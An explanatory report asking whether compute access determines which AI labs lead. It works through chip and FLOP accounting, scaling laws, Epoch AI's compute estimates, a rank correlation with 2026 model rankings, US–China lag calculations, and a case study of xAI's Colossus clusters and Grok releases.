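# Whether compute access determines which AI labs stay at the frontier

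## What compute is and how an AI lab uses it

Compute is the computing power that an artificial intelligence developer, usually called a lab, can use to research, train and run its models. Labs include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and, in China, DeepSeek and Moonshot. They all make large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Their designs have much in common but their chip supplies differ widely, which suggests that chips may decide who leads. Governments act on a version of this idea when they restrict chip exports or write laws that apply only above a certain size of training run. The idea is hard to test, partly because a lab uses compute for several purposes and people measure a lab's lead in several ways.

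### Chips and how to count them

An AI chip multiplies and adds decimal numbers quickly, performing many of these operations at once. Each multiplication or addition is a FLOP (floating-point operation). Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for training compute of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in the model, and a token is a word or a piece of one. Two of the six FLOP are used to compute the model's prediction, and the other four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a chip that on paper performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, would take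 about 96 years to do this, and 10,000 of them would take three and a half days. A real run takes longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another and much of training uses slower, more precise arithmetic.

Training compute is therefore chip speed times the number of chips times the length of the run, and labs have increased all three. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that in large training runs since 2018, chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. Total training compute grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year. (The separate rates multiply to a little less than that because each is missing data for different runs.) A lab that cannot get more chips can still train for longer, but only until a rival releases a better model.

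Labs use different chips, so the number of chips is a poor measure of a lab's compute. The usual measure is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which is the combined 8-bit speed of a lab's chips divided by that of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts Nvidia's newer GB200 as 2.53 H100e and lists Amazon's Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion operations per second, or about two thirds of an H100e. Some sources use a still newer Nvidia chip, the B300, as the unit, and their figures need converting before they can be compared with H100e figures. Both units are based on chips' specified speeds and leave out memory and the links between chips, which also affect how well a large cluster trains.

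Cloud companies own nearly all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and Google DeepMind uses what its parent company allocates to it. Epoch AI therefore counts the compute a lab uses for research and for serving models, regardless of who owns it. For example, chips that Google rents to Anthropic count as Anthropic's. Cloud partners also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and it is ambiguous whether those chips should count. Including or excluding them changes the estimates for the two labs by around 10 to 25%, so smaller differences between labs mean little.

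### Experiments, training and serving

The training run that produces a released model uses only part of a lab's compute. Before that run, researchers experiment with changes to the design, the data or the training procedure in smaller training runs. Labs also use chips to generate synthetic training data and to train models they never release. Together with the final training run, these uses make up R&D compute. How labs split it between experiments and final runs is only partly public.

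The final run has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then develops the model further, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attempts at tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, written when Jared Kaplan was Anthropic's chief science officer, describes post-training as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Post-training is hard to scale up quickly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this to the need for extensive testing, which itself uses time and compute, and for high-quality data that people have to design and collect.

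Running the finished model for users is called inference. It competes with research for the same chips, but its revenue also pays for them. Inference also affects how labs train their models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, point out that labs now train frontier models up to a hundred times past the point that would be cheapest for training alone, because a smaller model with more training costs less to run, both for users and during reinforcement learning. A lab may therefore rank high on total compute and lower on the size of its final training run, or the reverse.

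### The scaling law

Pretraining has a single measure of success, the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Suppose it gives "chocolate" 20%. The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.2, about 1.6. At 50% it would have been about 0.7. The average over a large body of text that the model has not trained on is its loss, and lower is better. (Perplexity, a term that many sources prefer, is the same quantity on another scale.)

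What made compute look decisive was the discovery that loss falls in a regular way as training grows. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by present standards, and fitted this curve:

loss = (K / compute)^0.05

K is a constant that depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. By this formula, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. A model with a loss of 2.00 would go to 1.78, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 1.59. To halve the loss with compute alone, a lab would need about a million times as much. If a lab has twice its rival's compute and everything else is equal, its loss is only 3 or 4% lower, and a modest difference in method could cancel that advantage. The formula is a strong reason to expect a lab with a hundredth of its rivals' compute to fall behind, but only a weak reason to expect the largest of several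 large labs to win.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the current form of the curve as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C is compute, A and α are constants, and L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute gets below. The exponent α is small in many language-model experiments and changes between regimes, so the same work treats the law as a local empirical model, not a theorem. Theorists are still working out why the law holds, although *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes that the pattern extends over many orders of magnitude and to images as well as text.

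Compute alone does not seem to explain recent data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's published figures for 13 of its models, all tested on the same unseen code. Loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Under a power law, the loss curve flattens if compute grows at a steady rate. A steepening curve means that compute grew much faster than before, that the lab got more out of each FLOP, or that the measurement is flawed, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects.

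Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post in which OpenAI's chief scientist released the figures, Pachocki (2026) argues for using loss to compare developers. Don't Worry About the Vase, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), welcomed the data but objected that loss covers only pretraining, and that it shifts with the tokenizer and training data, which makes comparisons between labs shaky. On the first point, Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

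### Effective compute

Two labs can use the same number of FLOP and get models of different capability. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a lab needs to reach a given level of capability, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that efficiency. A lab that trains with 10^25 FLOP and methods three times as efficient as its rival's has the same effective compute as the rival with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A lab can move ahead by buying more chips or by improving its methods, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which it did.

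Methods improve quickly. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year, or halved roughly every eight months. That estimate covers only pretraining, and post-training adds further gains. Still, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that over the longer history of language models, growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had.

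Some companies have to work on efficiency because they lack compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a recipe for training a model that matches a leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) using a small fraction of the compute. Magic says it does not yet have a large cluster, so efficiency is its only way to compete.

### The frontier, and how far behind it a lab is

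The frontier consists of the most capable models available at a given date and the labs that make them. To stay there, a lab has to keep releasing better models. People compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a score. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which every good model scores near the top. Benchmarks can also be too hard to be informative. In data from 2025, GPT-4, released in March 2023, solved 92% of a set of school arithmetic problems and 1% of a set modelled on a mathematics competition.

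A capability index gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index fits the formula

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, a its slope (how sharply scores rise with capability) and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. No model has to take every test. As Epoch AI explains, models that have taken several benchmarks let it work out how hard each is relative to the others, and that ties 41 benchmarks to one scale. The firm Artificial Analysis takes a simpler route. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of its index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth a quarter.

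Summarizing a model's performance in one number is largely defensible, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even when the two came from different fields. Some of that agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, which rank the same way on almost any test. Rankings differ more between benchmarks when the models were released within the same few months, as competing models from leading labs are.

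Index points are a poor unit. Epoch AI acknowledges that a score "on its own, is an abstract number". *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ: a step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as one from 85 to 100, because modelling assumptions set the intervals. Scores can also change when the models do not. They rose slightly when Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its graders in August 2026, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

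For these reasons, it is often clearer to measure the lag, which is the number of months another lab takes to match a frontier model, because a month is the same length on every index. A gap in points can be converted into months if the trend is known. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) reports that the frontier rises 16.6 points a year on Epoch's index, so a model 8 points behind is about six months behind. This conversion fails if the frontier speeds up. Lags can also mislead, since a lab may hold back a finished model for months, and only a minimum lag is known for a lab that has not yet caught up.

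### Three claims about compute

People who say that compute decides the race may mean that a lab needs a great deal of it to stay at the frontier, that a lab with a great deal of it will reach the frontier, or that the lab with the most will lead among well-supplied labs. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

A compute-poor lab, one with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute or less, would disprove the claim that large compute is necessary if its models matched the frontier over several releases. A single good model would not be enough. Nor would a match that depended on distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model), because the lab would be relying partly on someone else's compute. Spillover is a milder form of the same problem, since a follower can pick up methods through papers, staff moves and imitation without running the original experiments.

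A lab with frontier-scale chips whose models stay well behind would be strong evidence against the claim that large compute is sufficient. The comparison is fair only if the lab has had time to use the chips, because a cluster that came online last month cannot yet have produced a model.

The claim that compute determines how the labs that have it rank is the strongest and the easiest to get wrong. A lab with less compute that repeatedly made better models than labs with more would be evidence against it, if the gap in compute were larger than the error in the estimates and the comparison counted only R&D compute, since a lab may have many chips but need most of them to serve its users. If labs ranked in the same order by compute and by model quality, that would not prove the claim either. Good models attract customers and investors, whose money buys chips, so a lab may have more compute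 because it leads.

Whether compute is necessary depends on whether research labour, data or methods could replace it, and none of these is clearly independent of compute. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models compute for experiments as a separate input. It concludes that the length of task AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of compute, so a lab short of chips would also run short of new methods. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when compute and task length both rose steadily but so did many other things.

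Patel and Han trained small models on each year's public text collections and with each year's public training recipes. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. They suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text, and that research on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. Some methods may also help only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the invented example of a design that cuts compute by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A lab limited to small runs would have little reason to adopt that design and might never learn how much it saves in large ones.

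## Compute against model ranking across the leading labs

AI labs rarely disclose which chips they use, so comparisons of compute with model quality rely on outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American labs in December 2025. They include SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded as xAI and which is now part of SpaceX, and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division of Meta that builds its large models.

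| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's disclosure of its electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |
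| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Chip counts at known data centres |

These figures are for chips in use at the end of the year and go out of date quickly. OpenAI's compute, for example, quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

### How Epoch AI makes the estimates

For each lab, the researchers multiply a series of inputs, giving each uncertain one a range. They draw a value from each range, calculate the result, and repeat this many times. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that the median result is the estimate and that the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Some of the ranges are partly guesswork, so the intervals describe the researchers' uncertainty, not measured error rates.

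OpenAI has disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into chips by assuming that the power OpenAI added each year went to Nvidia chips in the same proportions Nvidia had sold them a few months earlier, to allow time for installation. An H100 draws 1,275 watts with its share of the server, a GB200 draws 1,833 watts, and other equipment adds about 14%. This gives 1.74 million H100 equivalents. Dividing OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by rental prices at the time gives 1.64 million, which is close for two methods that share few inputs.

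The Anthropic figure has a weaker basis because it starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had reasons to make a rival look small, so Epoch AI widens the range. The median of 1,377 megawatts, at 865 H100e per megawatt, comes to 1.19 million H100e. Spending suggests a lower total, since Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo implies that it had about three quarters of OpenAI's power. The gap may exist because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip. Two Amazon sites alone probably gave it 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, so a total above a million is believable.

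For Google DeepMind and Meta, it is hard to decide how much of the parent company's fleet belongs to the lab. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, of which some 69% was running. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used 46% of the running fleet, or 1.58 million, based on 35% of the half that serves Google's cloud business and 57% of the other half. Meta had about 1.72 million running, and roughly half went to systems that choose posts and advertisements. SpaceXAI's compute takes less guesswork to estimate because SpaceX has published chip counts for its data centres near Memphis. The model run in Epoch's documentation puts the lab at 635,000 rather than 615,000, but it ranks fifth with either figure.

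Google DeepMind may have been first, OpenAI was almost certainly ahead of Anthropic, and SpaceXAI was probably last. Anthropic could easily have ranked either above or below Meta.

### The rank correlation

Comparing model quality requires scores from the same index on the same day, because revisions to an index can change scores substantially. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026 and 47 in September, after Artificial Analysis changed some of the tests.

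On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, and the two labs held the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50, which leaves Meta and SpaceXAI fourth and fifth among the labs, probably in that order. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model outside Anthropic and OpenAI in September, whereas Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* lists SpaceXAI's August model at 31.

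Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of labs and d is the difference between a lab's two ranks.

| Lab | Compute rank, December 2025 | Model rank, October 2026 | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
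| Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6. With five labs, n × (n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

A rank correlation of 0.7 is weak evidence when it covers only five labs. Five labs can finish in 120 different orders, and 14 of those give a correlation of 0.7 or more. If model quality had nothing to do with compute, a correlation that high would still occur about 12% of the time. To get below the customary 5%, the two rankings would have to be identical or differ by a single swap of neighbouring labs.

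Small changes to the inputs also change the result. ρ falls to 0.6 if SpaceXAI was fourth and Meta fifth, or if Google is placed ahead of OpenAI on compute. Placing Meta ahead of Anthropic on compute, which the intervals easily allow, lowers it to 0.4.

The choice of month matters even more. On 8 July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 behind only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which made SpaceXAI the third-best lab although it had the least compute of the five. With the same compute figures, ρ is 0.3 if Google was fourth and 0.1 if Meta was. In August Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) put the lab level with OpenAI, and Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described both SpaceX and Meta as closing the gap on the leaders. Meta had overtaken SpaceXAI by September, and Google overtook Meta in October. Anthropic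 and OpenAI stayed at the top throughout, and in November Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked OpenAI's newest model second. Compute in December 2025 predicted OpenAI's position fairly well but predicted the order of the three labs behind the leaders poorly.

### Why the pattern is clearer over a wide range

Compute predicts performance much better when models differ in training compute by factors of a hundred or a thousand. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (2025) compares the estimated training FLOP of individual models with their scores on two benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, which consists of hard competition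 problems, the rise was about 17 points, with far more scatter.

Newer models also beat older ones that used the same compute. Denain's examples are DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3. Algorithmic efficiency accounts for this. If efficiency triples in a year, a model released a year later with the same compute should gain as much as it would from tripling compute, which is nearly 6 points on the GPQA slope.

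Now apply the same slope to a group of labs with similar amounts of compute. Suppose that everything apart from compute (the data, the methods, the release date) scatters scores with a standard deviation of 6 points. The number is invented, but it is about the size of that one-year gain. The correlation between compute and score is then

r = s / √(s² + 6²)

where s is the spread in scores that compute alone produces, or 12 points times the standard deviation of log₁₀(compute). For models whose compute has a standard deviation of one power of ten, s is 12 and r is 0.89. Among the five labs in December 2025 the standard deviation is only 0.16, so s is 1.9 and r is 0.31. Compute has exactly the same effect in both cases. In the second, the labs differ too little for it to stand out from everything else.

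SpaceXAI's and OpenAI's compute differs by a factor of 2.8, which is less than the growth in OpenAI's own compute during 2025. On the GPQA slope, that difference corresponds to 5 or 6 points. This estimate uses a lab's total compute as a rough proxy for the size of its training runs. Even if the slope is off by a good deal, the labs' predicted scores would still be close together.

### What else could produce or hide a correlation

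The most obvious problem with ranking labs on a single day is that the ranking includes some labs just after a release and others just before one. According to Artificial Analysis, Grok 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Grok 4.5, which came out just over a month earlier. Comparing each lab's best model over a year of releases would be fairer, although changes in the index version make that awkward.

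A model's ranking also depends on how much compute it uses on each question. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Opus 5.5 at different effort settings, which control how long it works on a task. It scored 35 at the lowest setting and 58 at the highest, which cost ten times as much. That 23-point difference is nearly three times the gap between Anthropic and Google. A lab can therefore rank higher by offering an expensive setting, without training a better model.

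Compute data for individual models is incomplete because leading labs mostly keep the size of their training runs secret. Denain had no compute estimate for many of the top performers, including OpenAI's o1. It is hard to know which way this biases the trend. Including the missing models would strengthen it if they were very large, but weaken it if they scored well mainly because of reinforcement learning on a base model of ordinary size.

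Total compute also includes chips that serve users. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, which leaves about 870,000 H100e for R&D. Most of Anthropic's compute spending that year went to research and training. If the share was 73%, Anthropic had as much R&D compute as OpenAI despite having a third less in total. Ranking labs by R&D compute would be a better test, but the public figures are too rough for that.

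There is also a delay between buying chips and releasing a model. Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts operating between half a quarter and two quarters after it is sold. Nvidia's GB200 systems took months longer in early 2025 because of overheating. After installation, a lab still has to run experiments, train the model and test it. Chips that were working in December 2025 could therefore have contributed to models released in mid-2026 or later, and outsiders cannot tell which month's compute to match with which model.

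The correlation depends on which compute estimates are used. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024 put Google DeepMind first with 420,000 H100e, followed by OpenAI with about 385,000, Meta with 248,000, Anthropic with 209,000 and SpaceXAI with 203,000. The correlation between that order and the October 2026 model ranking is 0.3. The intervals for the 2024 estimates are wide and most of them overlap, so 0.3 is no more reliable than 0.7.

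The most serious difficulty is that good models bring in revenue that buys chips, so model quality can also determine compute. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic moved to secure more compute as demand for its models grew. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with about 280,000 H100e, and part of a second one, for $1.25 billion a month. xAI had started both data centres for its own models before SpaceX acquired it. A comparison using compute figures for the end of 2026 will count those chips for Anthropic, so compute and model quality will appear to match more closely, even though Anthropic's good models came before the chips.

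Comparing earlier compute with later models reduces this problem. At the end of 2024, Anthropic had roughly half as much compute as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, yet it led the index in October 2026. This is evidence against the claim that compute determines the order among well-supplied labs. It is only weak evidence against the claim that a lab needs a lot of compute, since Anthropic was among the five best-supplied labs by the time it led.

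### From a compute gap to a lag

The American labs have amounts of compute too similar to test whether a lab needs large compute to stay at the frontier. Comparing them with Chinese labs is a better test because the gap is much wider. In a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Pilz and Khan (2026) project an average of 1.37 million B300e for the five largest American developers and 130,000 for the five largest Chinese developers, a ratio of about 10 to 1 with an 80% interval from 6 to 18.

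Epoch AI counts 110,000 chips of the B300's generation as about 278,000 H100e, or 2.5 each. At that rate, the two averages are about 3.5 million and 330,000 H100e, a ratio of more than 10 to 1 in arithmetic. The ratio is only 6.2 to 1 in memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read data from its memory. This smaller gap helps Chinese developers most with inference, where chips often spend much of their time waiting for data.

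Estimates of the overall American compute advantage over China are similar. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. National totals include chips that no AI lab uses, so the comparison by developer is more relevant here.

A ratio becomes a lag once the speed of progress is known. Suppose a lab's compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did, and its algorithmic efficiency improves threefold. Its effective compute then grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12 a year, or 12^t over t years. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods reaches the leader's present position when 12^t = 10. Taking logarithms,

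t = ln 10 / ln 12 = 2.303 / 2.485 = 0.93 years

or about 11 months. By then the leader has moved on by another factor of 10, so the follower stays 11 months behind for as long as the ratio and the growth rates hold.

The threefold efficiency figure is an older estimate for pretraining alone. Patel and Han's experiments with small models give a newer one. If their gains from better data and better recipes multiply, the combined gain is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Using 1.9 instead of 3 lengthens the lag to about 14 months. Changing other inputs has effects of a similar size.

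| Compute gap | Yearly growth in follower's compute | Yearly efficiency gain | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4× | 3× | 11 months |
| 10 | 4× | 1.9× (Patel and Han) | 14 months |
| 10 | 3.3× (growth in world AI compute) | 3× | 12 months |
| 6.2 (memory bandwidth) | 4× | 3× | 9 months |
| 18 (top of the 80% interval) | 4× | 3× | 14 months |
| 10 | none | 3× | 25 months |

The growth rate for the world's AI compute comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The last row shows a follower that could get no more chips. It would need more than two years to reach today's frontier with better methods alone, while the leader kept pulling further ahead.

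Faster progress shortens the lag even if the compute gap stays the same. If efficiency improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, a tenfold compute gap would equal a lag of one year instead of about two. This may be relevant to 2026, since OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster than in earlier years. A shrinking lag is therefore weak evidence that a follower has gained ground in compute.

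Freedom Frequency's article puts the actual American lead at six to nine months. Most of the calculated lags are longer, which suggests Chinese labs do somewhat better than their compute alone would predict. Spillover and distillation could explain the difference, since followers in the calculation have the same methods as the leaders but get no help from the leaders' models. A follower that spends a smaller share of its compute on inference than the leaders do would also have a smaller gap in R&D compute than in total compute.

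The observed lead is uncertain because it depends on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis moved from version 4.3 of its index to version 5, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The best open-weight model in version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 46. It was well behind Claude Opus 5.5 but only 4 points behind Google DeepMind's best model, so a lab with far less compute can still come close to some of the leading labs.

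The same formula gives very short lags for the American labs. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic in December 2025, which corresponds to less than two months of progress. Its compute advantage over SpaceXAI corresponds to about five months. A delayed release could erase the lead over Anthropic, and a good run of research could close the gap with SpaceXAI.

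## xAI: a large chip cluster built in a short time

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Less than two years later, one of its models topped a widely followed ranking, mainly because the lab had bought Nvidia chips and put them into use very quickly. SpaceX acquired the lab in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. The lab now calls itself SpaceXAI, but it was called xAI when it built its cluster.

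### Colossus

Most of xAI's chips are in and around Memphis, Tennessee, in a complex called Colossus. The first building was a disused Electrolux factory, so xAI did not have to build a shell before installing chips. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, give the construction time as 122 days. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), which relies on satellite images, permits and company statements, gives 131 days. It counts from the first sign of work, a new road, on 24 April 2024 to the first 100,000 H100e on 2 September.

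Power was the other constraint. For the second site, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests that the company chose that location to get faster approval.

| Date | Colossus 1 (H100e) | Colossus 2 (H100e) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 100,000 | – | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | 200,000 | – | 200,000 |
| July 2025 | 276,000 | – | 276,000 |
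| November 2025 | 276,000 | 278,000 | 554,000 |
| April 2026 | 276,000 | 556,000 | 832,000 |
| June 2026 | 276,000 | 1,112,000 | 1,388,000 |

Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $12.9 billion for Colossus 1 and $35.8 billion for Colossus 2.

Having so many chips in one place mattered because it shortened the largest training runs. At its specified 8-bit speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs 10^26 FLOP in about six days. Real training might reach a sixth of that speed, so the same run would take five weeks. With 10,000 chips it would take almost a year, and rivals would have moved on to newer models before it finished.

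Epoch AI estimates that xAI had less total compute at the end of 2024 than any of the other four large American labs. But its Colossus 1 site was the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's records from September 2024 until June 2025, when the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed it.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, less than six months after the first 100,000 chips came online. It was the first model in the database behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) with an estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers, Grok 3 entered in first place. It held or shared that place for about five weeks, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it in late March. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, so a first place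 there is weaker evidence of capability than a first place on an index of hard tests.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. By its own account, the lab used about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3, roughly as much as it used for pretraining. Grok 4 scored 73 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, against 70 for both OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its lead lasted four weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5. In November 2025 an update, Grok 4.1, returned xAI to the top of Chatbot Arena for one day, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

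Short leads are normal when several labs release models in turn, so losing first place after a month is weak evidence by itself that a lab is falling behind. Whether the lab's next model retakes the lead matters more, and in 2026 xAI's new models mostly did not retake it.

### Cursor and the models of 2026

SpaceX agreed in 2026 to buy Cursor, an AI coding tool, for $60 billion. That is more than the combined capital cost of both Colossus sites, which Epoch AI estimates at $48.7 billion. According to The Decoder, SpaceX would owe Cursor $1.5 billion in cash and $8.5 billion as a deferred fee for services if the deal fell through.

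Cursor had a large group of paying programmers and a record of their work, neither of which chips could supply. A coding tool can log the changes a model proposes, whether the programmer keeps them and what the programmer does next. This data is useful for post-training, and a lab with few professional users has little of it. xAI was also late to sell products to businesses. Martin Peers of The Information called SpaceX "late to the party" in both coding models and voice agents.

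Grok 4.5, which came out on 8 July 2026, was the first model to benefit. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that xAI trained it alongside Cursor, and Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reports that it combined a base model of 1.5 trillion parameters with Cursor's coding data. It made xAI the third-best lab on the Artificial Analysis index, as noted above. The improvement could equally have come from Cursor's data or from more compute, since Colossus 2 had doubled in size by April, and xAI has published nothing that would separate the two.

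Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (Hall, 2026) reports the company's claim to have caught up with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Grok 4.6 did tie Claude Opus 5 at 59 on Artificial Analysis' index of agentic work, meaning tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps, according to a post that Musk shared and that 24/7 Wall St. reproduces in *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). *Grok 4.6 vs 4.7* (Basenor, 2026) reports that Musk conceded Claude Fable 5 was "smarter overall" and recommended Grok for its speed and price.

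In the same exchange, Musk said Grok 4.7 had a good chance of exceeding every current model. A month later, a week before Grok 4.7's release, he put it roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 5.0 and below Opus 5.1, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *马斯克放话* (2026). He expected Grok 4.8 to be clearly better, and thought Grok 4.9 might match OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable and Grok 5 might beat everything.

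On 10 November 2026 Musk said that Grok 4.8, still unreleased, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) also reports his forecast that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. The forecast for Grok 4.7 had failed by his own assessment, so this one deserves less weight. Even if he is right, Grok 5 would be passing a model that Anthropic had released by early October. His admission about Grok 4.8 is better evidence than the forecast because it went against his commercial interests.

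Grok 4.8 had not come out by 6 December. Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, traces a rumoured launch date of 9 December to a faint "9" in a teaser image and notes that there are no benchmark results. xAI has also started to use competitors' models in its own product. In October Musk confirmed that Grok Bot, the lab's assistant, would use Claude Opus 5.5 for some requests (Miranda, 2026, *Elon Musk dobla las manos y confirma que usará la IA*).

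### Renting out Colossus

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for the use of all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, a total of about 325,000 Nvidia chips by Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) count. Three months earlier, Musk had been calling Anthropic "evil" (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). In June, Google signed a similar contract with SpaceX for about 110,000 Nvidia chips at $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to the regulatory filing quoted in Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026).

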